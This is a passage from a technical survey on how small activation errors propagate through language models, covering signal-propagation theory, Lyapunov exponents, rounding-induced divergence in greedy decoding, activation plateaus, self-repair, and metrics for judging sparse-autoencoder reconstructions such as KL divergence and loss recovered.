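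In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, differences die out and distinct inputs end up with almost the same representation. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, nearly identical inputs move apart until the difference between them is comparable in size to the activations. Each layer multiplies the length of a small difference by √χ, so over 20 layers χ = 1.44 gives the 38-fold growth in the example above, and χ = 0.81 gives the reduction to 0.12 times the original length.

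Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected this transition to training. Below the transition, the squared difference falls as χ^L, so information about the input survives for about 1/|ln χ| layers, or roughly 5 layers at χ = 0.81 and 100 at χ = 0.99. Very deep networks of this type can therefore train only when they start close to χ = 1.

ReLU networks show why the settled scale q matters. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for half of the random inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2. Without biases, each layer also multiplies the mean square of the activations by σ_w²/2. The difference and the activations therefore grow or shrink in proportion, and the relative error stays the same for any χ.

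The theory can't be applied directly to a trained transformer. Training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, so the cross terms may not average out. Residual connections also change the result. Jaca and colleagues cite earlier work in which these connections turned exponential growth or decay with depth into a much slower, polynomial change.

### Lyapunov exponents in trained models

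The Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of chaos in physics, describes the average growth of small differences without assuming random weights. In physics, it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth per step. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a transformer has only finitely many layers, so this limit does not exist. They use the finite-time version,

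λᵢ = (1/L) ln sᵢ

where sᵢ is a singular value of the Jacobian for all L layers together. The largest exponent belongs to the most sensitive direction. Growth of 1.2 per layer corresponds to λ = 0.18, and a factor of 0.9 to −0.11.

Farid measured these exponents in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from different stages of training. He used eleven checkpoints of a 6-layer model with 70 million parameters and six checkpoints of a 12-layer model with 160 million. For eight prompts of 16 tokens, he estimated the largest singular value of the Jacobian of each layer and of the whole stack of layers.

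Training made individual layers much more sensitive. With the growth of the activation itself subtracted, the average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. A typical layer of the trained 160-million-parameter model therefore stretches its most sensitive direction about ninefold relative to the activation. The exponent for the whole stack changed far less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. Farid did not subtract the growth of the activation from this exponent.

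To compare layers and stack on the same basis, Farid divides the logarithm of the stack's largest stretch by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers. This ratio would be 1 if the most stretched direction of each layer passed exactly into that of the next. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. His rounded figures for the larger model imply approximately the following:

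| Pythia-160M | Product of the layers' largest stretches | Largest stretch of the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30,000 | 220 |
| After training | 5 × 10¹³ | 1,000 |

The product in the middle column is tighter than a true Lipschitz bound because it uses the derivatives at actual inputs rather than the worst ones. After training, it still overestimates the end-to-end sensitivity by a factor of more than ten billion. The direction of the change is the same in both models, but the models are small and the prompts short, so the exact ratio may not carry over to larger ones. Measuring single layers would suggest that training had made the network extremely fragile, but its end-to-end sensitivity rose only moderately.

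A thousandfold stretch is the worst case, however, and most errors will grow less. Jaca and colleagues tracked small random perturbations of one token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer). The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, as a theory based on Jacobians predicts, except when the initial perturbations were so small that rounding limited how small the later ones could be.

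In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise at layers 1, 12 and 24 of LLaMA-2-7B. With noise of one part in 10,000, the relative error grew at every subsequent layer, wherever they had added it. Jaca and colleagues saw a late decline instead, perhaps because the models, injection points and measures differ. Jing and colleagues attribute the growth to a product of Jacobians with spectral norms above 1, but Farid's results show that such norms alone don't ensure much growth. Rounding could also affect errors this small, though Jing and colleagues consider it ruled out because the behaviour changes smoothly as the noise increases. At one part in 100, noise added in the middle and late layers shrank, so the growth rate of a tiny error can't be assumed to hold for a larger one.

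### Errors at the scale of rounding

Even an unmodified network has small errors, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. If each sum is rounded to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size or the hardware changes, so two runs of the same model can differ in their last digits.

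Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested the effect of differences this small by moving the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in tiny steps, using 32-bit arithmetic. They divided each change in the final activation by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero because most steps rounded away completely. A few steps caused a sudden jump, which raised the mean to between 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and the prompts.

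Islam and colleagues distinguish three ranges. The smallest perturbations have no effect, slightly larger ones cause erratic jumps through rounding, and still larger ones grow as the Jacobian predicts. For one prompt in Llama, they searched for the largest perturbation that left the final activation identical in every bit. It was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 singular directions, although the singular values ranged from nearly 0 to 615. At this scale, the spacing of the stored numbers matters more than the direction of the error. (These flat stretches are far smaller than activation plateaus, the regions around real activations in which a trained network's output barely changes.)

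The very large ratios come from dividing a rounding jump by a tiny step, not from the model enlarging ordinary errors a millionfold. A jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹⁰ is a million, and a smaller step would make the ratio larger. In these tests, the final activation changed by at most about 0.015 in total. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 noisy runs, their estimate for the most sensitive direction fell from more than 900 to about 600, close to the true singular value of 615.

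Such small changes can still decide the next token when two logits are almost equal. Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie and varied the embedding on a fine grid, changing it by at most 10⁻⁸ along each axis. The winning token differed in 15 to 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring grid points. On ordinary prompts, the same model's top two logits differed by more than 0.5 on average, and this gap barely shrank during the tests.

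### From one changed token to a different text

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the next input. Greedy decoding always adds the most probable token, so it should give the same text each time. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which divide their bits differently between range and precision. Depending on the test, 49 to 100 per cent of prompts produced different texts in the two formats.

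The errors in the final activations were about equally large for prompts that diverged and prompts that did not. The two groups differed in the gap between the top two logits. In TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged, and at 30 of these divergences the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16. In a matched set of prompts that did not diverge, the median gap was 5.9, compared with a typical logit error of 0.026.

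The error in the activations still matters. Running both versions entirely in 32-bit precision removed every divergence. Recomputing only the output matrix in 32-bit precision, at steps where the gap was below 0.001, raised the number of matching texts from 41 to 63. Du and colleagues attribute another 29 cases, where the gap was larger, to errors accumulated in the earlier layers.

The output can change even when the number format stays the same. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared mathematically identical ways of running Qwen3-0.6B. Padding the prompt to a standard length changed 68 per cent of 150 texts within 128 tokens. Speculative decoding, which checks several guessed tokens in one pass, changed 60 per cent. An exact rerun changed none of 60 texts. Across these tests and runs in batches of four, all 296 first differences occurred where the gap between the top two logits was at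 most 0.375. Only 10.9 per cent of positions had a gap that small.

Longer texts are more likely to diverge. With speculative decoding, 32 per cent of texts had diverged after 64 tokens and 60 per cent after 128, which is close to a constant risk of 0.7 per cent per token. At that rate, almost every text of 1,000 tokens would diverge, even though more than 99 per cent of individual token choices match.

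Until the two runs generate different tokens, the error exists only in their activations. Jaca and colleagues found that in about 90 per cent of the pairs they compared, the texts stayed identical for a while and then separated abruptly at the first changed token. The distance between activations could even shrink before that token. After it, the runs have different tokens as input, so they no longer differ by just a small error. A smooth exponential curve fits this pattern poorly, so a Lyapunov exponent over generated tokens does little to predict when the texts will separate.

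Attention carries the hidden error forward. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and uses them to compute later attention weights and outputs. Khan and R tried to repair speculative decoding by returning to ordinary one-token decoding whenever the gap was small. While the repair still used the cache written by the speculative passes, it only reduced the number of differing texts from 61 to 58 out of 100. Rebuilding the cache with one-token passes removed all the differences but took about seven passes per token. Jaca and colleagues obtained related evidence by limiting how far back attention could reach. With a window of intermediate size, the perturbed prompt passed out of reach while the generated tokens were still identical, and the texts never diverged.

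The usual measurements of KL divergence do not capture this process because they give the original and the altered model the same preceding text at every position, so a changed choice at one position can't affect the next. The two models can therefore have a low average divergence on fixed text and still generate long texts that share little wording.

Outputs with different wording can still give the same result. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in both BF16 and FP16. Only 26 per cent of the programs were identical token for token, but in 97.6 per cent of the pairs, both programs passed the tests or both failed. On mathematics problems, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong on 19 of 100 prompts. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy was 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16.

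## How trained networks absorb a small difference

Random noise in a trained network often fades from layer to layer, even though a product of Jacobians can grow very large. Many real activations can also change a lot before the output changes.

### Noise that fades

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer network that they had trained to classify small photographs. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with 10 per cent of that input's length, and measured the relative error at every later layer. The error fell rapidly with depth.

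Their explanation starts with a single matrix M and an input x. If η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the noise sensitivity of M at x is

ψ = E‖M(x + ‖x‖η) − Mx‖² / ‖Mx‖² = ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values. M stretches random noise by the root mean square of the singular values, but it can stretch x by as much as the largest one. The relative error therefore falls whenever M stretches the real activation more than it stretches an average direction.

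Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions, of which it triples 10 and shrinks the other 990 to a tenth. The activation lies along one of the 10, and the next two layers stretch the same directions in the same way. An error with 10 per cent of the activation's length then develops as follows:

| | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
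| Random error | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Random error, relative | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Error within the 10 directions | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Error within the 10 directions, relative | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first layer removes nearly all of the random error outside the 10 directions. The remaining error grows in length at the same rate as the activation, so the relative error levels off at 1 per cent.

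Arora and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favours real activations using the layer cushion, the smallest value of 1/√ψ over the training inputs. The cushion was much larger after training than with random weights, especially from the eighth layer onwards. They also trained two copies of AlexNet, another image classifier, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels. Both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, but the copy with correct labels had the larger cushion. Fitting the training set alone did not produce as much stability, which suggests that the stability comes from learning regularities in the data.

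Noise stability also lets a network tolerate compression. Arora and colleagues approximated each weight matrix with a sum of random matrices, whose error behaves much like Gaussian noise. Ignoring constants and the dependence on depth, they estimated that layer 12 of VGG-19 needs only about 1 per cent of its parameters. For layer 6, the estimate was nearly six times its actual number of parameters, so the analysis does not show that this layer can be compressed. The analysis covers only noise-like errors, not errors that lie mainly in directions that later layers amplify.

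### Flat regions around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how far an activation can move before the output changes noticeably. They ran 10-token texts through GPT-2 Small and took the residual stream at the last position, just before the second block. They then rotated this vector towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured the KL divergence of the output. The divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from artificial vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

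A rotation of 40 degrees is a large error by the usual measures of representation fidelity, with a relative error of 2 sin 20°, or 68 per cent, and a cosine similarity of 0.77. The network's output may still hardly change if the error points in a random direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the network responds more to meaningful changes. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in this result, because baseline effects he had found in later work with Lee might explain much of the difference. The output is far less sensitive to random directions with no preferred orientation than to random directions with the covariance of real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations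 composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found the same ordering as Heimersheim and Mendel. The output changed most steeply at an average distance of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards artificial ones. But they used the same kind of baseline, so their result doesn't settle the doubt.

The note does not withdraw the finding that plateaus exist, and Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, observed them in larger models. They took two prompts with activations A and B after the first layer, replaced the activation of the first prompt with

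A + α(B − A)

and increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original value. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The final activation stayed almost the same at first, jumped sharply somewhere in the middle, and then stayed almost the same again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two sentences that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as movement inside a single stable region.

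They then repeated the interpolation with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the curves were nearly straight. The jump became steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. During a typical interpolation, hundreds or thousands of the network's gates changed sign, but the output crossed only one visible boundary. Stable regions therefore seem to be much larger than the regions in which the network is exactly linear.

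Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. This exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method, since a later experiment with rotations found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Networks tolerate small changes to an artificial activation less well than to a real one, even when the artificial one is built from realistic parts. Giglemiani and colleagues decomposed real GPT-2 activations with an SAE, replaced the active features with others that are active about equally often, and recombined them. The plateaus around the resulting vectors were much less pronounced than those around real activations. Choosing features with realistic angles between them reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, and the SAE's own error accounted for very little of it. The tolerance measured around real activations therefore may not extend to edited ones.

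### How layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large and recorded the activations at each later layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with every layer making the flat parts flatter and the boundary sharper. To find which components were responsible, the researchers held the output of one kind of block fixed at its average over the interpolation. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus, so normalization is not necessary for them.

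A simple function illustrates the process. Let t be the fraction of the way from activation A to activation B, and suppose that each layer changes it to

t² / (t² + (1 − t)²)

A point that starts at t = 0.3 moves to 0.16, then to 0.03, and after three layers to 0.001, which is almost back at A. Points near the middle move apart. Two points at 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart at the start and 0.16 apart after three layers.

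Shinkle and Heimersheim found this pattern in the derivatives of the actual MLPs. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians was low on the plateaus and rose abruptly at the boundary, where more hidden units than usual also switched on or off. However, this norm combines all directions, so it could be low on a plateau even if the MLP were sensitive to changes in a few directions there.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the boundaries in four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation around a circle and measured how fast the output of a later layer moved. Two real activations usually lay in separate regions of slow movement, with a barrier of fast movement between them, while two artificial activations usually shared one slow region. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs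 from artificial ones with an accuracy score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through the layers. Real activations normally get a little longer at each layer. Many artificial ones shrank at first, but after several layers their growth approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as error correction. The evidence is indirect, because an activation can grow at the normal rate and still lead to the wrong output.

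Crossing a boundary changes what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first position of the answer across a boundary towards refusal. The model refused to answer, even though they edited no later activations. In another test, they pushed activations from English text towards Chinese. Sizing each push to land the activation in the slow region across the boundary worked better than the best fixed size. On a type of text they had not used for tuning, it raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent. This modest gain shows that the location of these regions has some effect on the output.

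### Feature-specific error correction

One theory is that networks suppress errors because their own features interfere with one another. A language model probably represents more features (such as a language, a tone or a grammatical number) than its activations have coordinates. The directions of different features must therefore overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. As a result, an active feature produces a weak false signal on many others. If the network computes with these features layer after layer, the false signals accumulate unless something removes them.

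A threshold can absorb a small difference. Suppose a feature with strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.1 on a second feature, and the unit that detects the second feature outputs max(0, u − 0.3), where u is the signal it receives. The false signal then has no effect. A random error of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions also has no effect, because it typically contributes only about 0.016 in any one feature's direction. An error of the same length in the second feature's direction is well above the threshold and changes the output.

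If this mechanism is right, errors that mix features should also be easier to suppress than errors along a single feature. An error along one feature crosses the threshold at a length of 0.3. An error split evenly between two perpendicular features crosses it at a length of about 0.42, when each component reaches 0.3.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They changed an activation a at an early layer by rotating it through an angle θ towards a direction d:

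a(θ) = a cos θ + ‖a‖ d⊥ sin θ

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. The rotation doesn't change the length of a, so a change in length can't account for any effect. They measured the change in the residual stream after the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this change exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each pair of directions.

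As candidates for real features, they used contrastive directions. The one for gender, for example, is the average difference between activations for matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they found the plateau-breaking angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the pure directions and then the angle θ for many mixtures. A mixture has weights cos φ and sin φ on the two directions. They fitted the results with a superellipse:

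(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and once each axis is rescaled by its sensitivity, a mixture of directions breaks the plateau at the same rotation as a pure direction. For larger p, the curve bulges outwards because mixtures need a larger rotation to break the plateau.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
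| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by maximizing the downstream change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median exponent for contrastive directions was 2.30. It fell steadily to about 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned these directions towards random ones. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, at other layers, and with KL divergence as the measure of change.

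An exponent of 2.3 indicates a small effect. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone to break the plateau. This factor is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.41 if each feature has a completely separate threshold. The true effect may be larger, because contrastive directions are only estimates of the network's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

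The difference between 2 and 2.3 still matters for theory. With p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form such as eᵀGe, which has no more independent directions than the activation has coordinates, so it can't single out more features than that. An exponent above 2 removes this limit. A quadratic response could also produce such an exponent for a single pair of directions if their effects partly cancel. In other pairs, though, the effects should reinforce each other and give exponents below 2, so cancellation is unlikely to explain a median of 2.30 over 318 pairs unless it is systematic.

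The result does not prove that networks compute in superposition, or that a direction with a high exponent is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents, and their preliminary finding was that many did not otherwise behave like features.

### Other explanations of plateaus

Plateaus may have a simpler cause than superposition or a special correction mechanism. Small variations in a text, such as a different set of worked examples before the same question, rarely change the right continuation, so a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for many similar activations. Training does not impose this requirement on activations that no text produces, so the model may respond erratically to them. The finding that plateaus sharpen with training fits both this explanation and error correction, so it can't be used to choose between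 them.

However, it explains only why training would favour plateaus, not how the weights produce them. The final softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the activations in late layers are flat too, and the flattening builds up over many MLPs. In that broad sense the network corrects errors. It is much less certain that it does so to remove interference between features, and the exponents above 2 are the most specific evidence for this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that real activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions and the layers move nearby points back onto it. This would not require fixed feature directions.

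Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations are another source of stability. A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and an activation x lies at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from that boundary. If the weights don't cancel its effect, one enormous entry in x can make this distance large for every unit, so that a small error switches none of them.

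They tested this in a small GPT model by setting the four largest entries to zero. The share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack fell from 59 to 2 per cent, whereas zeroing four random entries left it at 57 per cent. But zeroing the largest entries also cut the model's accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent, so it damaged much more than the model's stability. Also, being far from the boundaries only makes the network linear near x, and a linear function can still be steep. In language models, massive activations tend to occur at the first token and at punctuation, while the plateau experiments mostly changed the last token. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the plateaus.

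### Self-repair

Networks can also absorb much larger disturbances. When researchers delete a whole component, such as an attention head, the output often changes by less than the component had contributed, because later components compensate for some of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

Trained networks absorb a small difference partly because some components normally oppose others. McGrath and colleagues observed in 2023 that later MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components have added to the residual stream. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later component that depends on it adds −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If the first component is deleted, the second may stop opposing it, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that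 small groups of MLP neurons produce this effect. LayerNorm also contributes, because if a deletion reduces the norm of the residual stream, normalization scales up everything that remains.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensation known as "repair" is already present in the intact network, rather than being a reaction to damage. In four language models, they found that 68 of the 81 downstream units they examined respond linearly, as own + γλ, where λ is the size of the intervention. The later component in the example also responds linearly, since it always adds −0.7 times whatever the first one adds. Such compensation reduces ordinary approximation errors as well. If the first component is off by 0.1, the logit is off by only 0.03. Unlike a plateau, this compensation reduces errors of every size by the same proportion.

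Fixed counterweights may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a 2026 study of compression, deleted ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. As it did so, backup heads increasingly took over, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens stopped doing so. This suppression had almost vanished by the tenth deletion, so reducing it further could compensate for little more damage. The backup heads did not respond in the same way when the study removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the backup heads' inputs, so part of the response must travel through other components.

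Self-repair makes output fidelity harder to interpret. If replacing a component with an approximation changes the output only slightly, the approximation may have preserved the component's function, or later components may have compensated for its loss.

### Damping and growth in the same network

Damping and growth are mostly compatible, because most of a random error can shrink while the small part that lies in the most sensitive directions grows. An error can also grow in length while shrinking relative to the activation.

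Jing and colleagues found that tiny noise kept growing while larger noise could shrink. This is harder to reconcile with plateaus, because a plateau should suppress the smaller error at least as well as the larger one. Perhaps plateaus are flat only compared with the jump at their edge. An error that grows tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, would be invisible on a graph that also shows the jump.

The edge matters most for large approximation errors. In the earlier example of movement between A and B, suppose the original activation is A and two approximations, at t = 0.45 and t = 0.55, have similar representation errors. The next three layers reduce the first error, moving that approximation back to t = 0.17, but increase the second, moving that approximation to t = 0.83 and towards the wrong output.

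## Measuring how an error travels to the output

An error can grow or shrink in the downstream layers, so the surest way to find out how a reconstruction affects the predictions is to run those layers on it.

### Substitution at one layer

In the basic procedure, the researcher runs the model twice on the same text. The first run saves the activation h at the chosen layer and the output probabilities p at every position. In the second run, the approximation h' replaces h, and the remaining layers compute new probabilities q with their original weights. Comparing p with q gives the KL divergence and the top-1 agreement. Scoring p and q against the actual next tokens gives the change in cross-entropy, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost.

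Only the activation differs between the two runs, so any difference in the output comes from the replacement. Replacing h with an exact copy of itself is a useful check, because the KL divergence should then be zero, apart from rounding. If it isn't, the code is probably writing to the wrong layer or position.

The result also depends on whether the first token is included, because massive activations often occur there and every later position can attend to it. Delisle and Tan found that one direction in Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 97 per cent of the variance with the first position included and 3 per cent without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still accounted for 99.7 per cent without it. Leaving the first token's activation intact could therefore make the test much easier in one model and change little in another.

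Substitution at one layer measures the total effect of the replacement, but not where the damage arises. A KL divergence of 1 nat could come from a large reconstruction error or from a small one that a later layer amplifies.

### The error at every later layer

To find where the error grows, the researcher saves the residual stream after every block in both runs and computes the relative error at each depth, as Arora and colleagues did for random noise. A rise in relative error points to the layers that enlarge the error, but a fall may only mean that the activation grew, so it helps to plot the lengths of the error and the activation as well.

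The curve can also fall while the effect on the output grows. Suppose an error has a component of 0.5 in a coordinate that the output ignores and 0.1 in one that it uses. If the next layer removes the first component and doubles the second, the length of the error drops from 0.51 to 0.2, but the change in the logits doubles.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives an example of such a disagreement in an image encoder. It compares removing a feature in one SAE with making the corresponding edit in another SAE trained from a different random start. In one case, the edit passed the test at the edited layer, with an error of 0.178, but failed at the output, with an error of 0.451. The study also followed eight cases of consistent disagreement between the two tests through the encoder's later layers.

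### Jacobian estimates

The quadratic estimate ½eᵀGe predicts the KL divergence from derivatives at the original activation, without running the model on h'. Its main advantage is that the logit change it uses, Je, is linear in e. A researcher can therefore split the error into parts, such as one for each token position, and compute how much each part changes the logits. These changes add up to the total change, which is generally not true of the effects of separate substitutions.

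The estimate is accurate only for small errors. An easy test is to insert h + te for several values of t between 0 and 1 and divide each measured KL divergence by t². If the ratio stays constant up to t = 1, the estimate holds for the whole error. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the ratio for the error that flips the class rises from 0.22 to 0.26, so the estimate is slightly low. In the version with a sharp boundary, the ratio is zero until t = 1/3 and then climbs steeply, which shows that the derivatives at h do not reflect the boundary.

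### Several layers and tokens at once

Explaining a computation that spans several layers requires replacing the activations at all of them with SAE reconstructions. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) calls the two ways of doing this teacher-forced and sequential-online replacement. In teacher-forced replacement, each SAE receives the clean activation from the unmodified run. In sequential-online replacement, each SAE receives the activation from the modified run, so later SAEs must encode activations that already contain errors and may differ from their training data.

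Teacher forcing can hide most of the compounding of errors across layers. If every replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, the output depends only on the last activation written. For independently trained SAEs, that activation is a reconstruction of a clean one, so a teacher-forced test of four layers tests only the last layer.

The two procedures can give very different results. Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs for four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. Their method, ReSAE, fits a linear map (plus a constant) from one selected layer to the next and trains the later SAE only on what this map fails to predict. With teacher forcing, ReSAEs raised the cross-entropy by 0.026 to 0.058, depending on the spacing of the layers. In the online test, they raised it by 0.743 to 1.093, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371.

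In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, but gave lower cross-entropy with teacher forcing. Online, ReSAEs were better only with 160 or 320 active features per layer. With very few active features, ordinary SAEs did better.

To check whether single-layer tests predict the joint result, Poduval and colleagues subtract the sum of the separate loss increases from the joint increase and call the difference overinteraction. If two replacements raise the loss by 0.5 and 0.4 separately and by 0.7 together, the overinteraction is −0.2. A positive value means that the errors compound. In Pythia-1.4B, the ordinary SAEs had large negative values, but the joint damage can still be severe when the value is negative. Two replacements may destroy the same information, and the sum of their separate loss increases counts that damage twice.

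The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs in every layer. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), such models match the original output in only about 50 per cent of cases, even for relatively simple behaviours. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes this full replacement model from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back to each MLP output. On an unedited prompt, the local model reproduces the original output by construction, so this match is not evidence that the reconstructions are good.

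The result also depends on how many tokens are replaced. If only the last position receives a reconstruction, attention still reads clean information from every earlier position, so the test misses errors that combine across positions.

### The loss recovered score

A loss increase of 0.4 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers put it on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. *Aligned Training*, for example, uses three cross-entropies: H_orig for the original model, H* for the model with the reconstruction, and H₀ for the model with the activations set to zero. The score is

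loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H_orig)

The zero baseline is a problem because almost any reconstruction beats it. Setting the whole residual stream to zero in the middle of a network destroys everything the network has computed about the text and gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the zeroed model has 11.0, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Suppose also that always predicting the overall token frequencies gives 7.0, and that predicting from the preceding token alone gives 5.4.

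| Predictor | Loss | Perplexity | Loss recovered from zeros | Loss recovered from token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| With a good reconstruction | 3.4 | 30 | 95% | 90% |
| With a poor reconstruction | 4.2 | 67 | 85% | 70% |
| Preceding token only | 5.4 | 221 | 70% | 40% |
| Token frequencies only | 7.0 | 1,097 | 50% | 0% |
| Activations set to zero | 11.0 | 59,874 | 0% | −100% |

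A predictor that uses none of the text recovers half of the loss, and one that uses only the previous token recovers 70 per cent. The poor reconstruction more than triples the perplexity but still scores 85 per cent. If zeroing had produced a higher loss of 15, the same reconstruction would have scored 90 per cent.

Scores for different parts of a network aren't comparable either. If setting one MLP's output to zero raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.1 recovers 50 per cent. The same loss after a replacement in the residual stream would score 99 per cent.

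At any one site, the baseline changes the scores of reconstructions but not their ranking, whereas in circuit analysis it can change both. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections thought to explain a behaviour, and researchers test it by replacing the signals outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the one with the lower KL divergence did worse on held-out prompts. On a task where the model must supply a later year than the one given, this happened in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. The wrongly preferred circuit was 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

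The comparison slightly favours signals from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used them to measure performance on the held-out prompts. Zeros weren't always the worst choice. On a task about identifying the right name in a sentence, they misranked 19.5 per cent of pairs, while average activations misranked 24.7 per cent.

### Loss as equivalent compute

Gao and colleagues propose measuring the loss in terms of pretraining compute. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted, then divide by the compute used to train the original model. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but the resulting loss corresponded to only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

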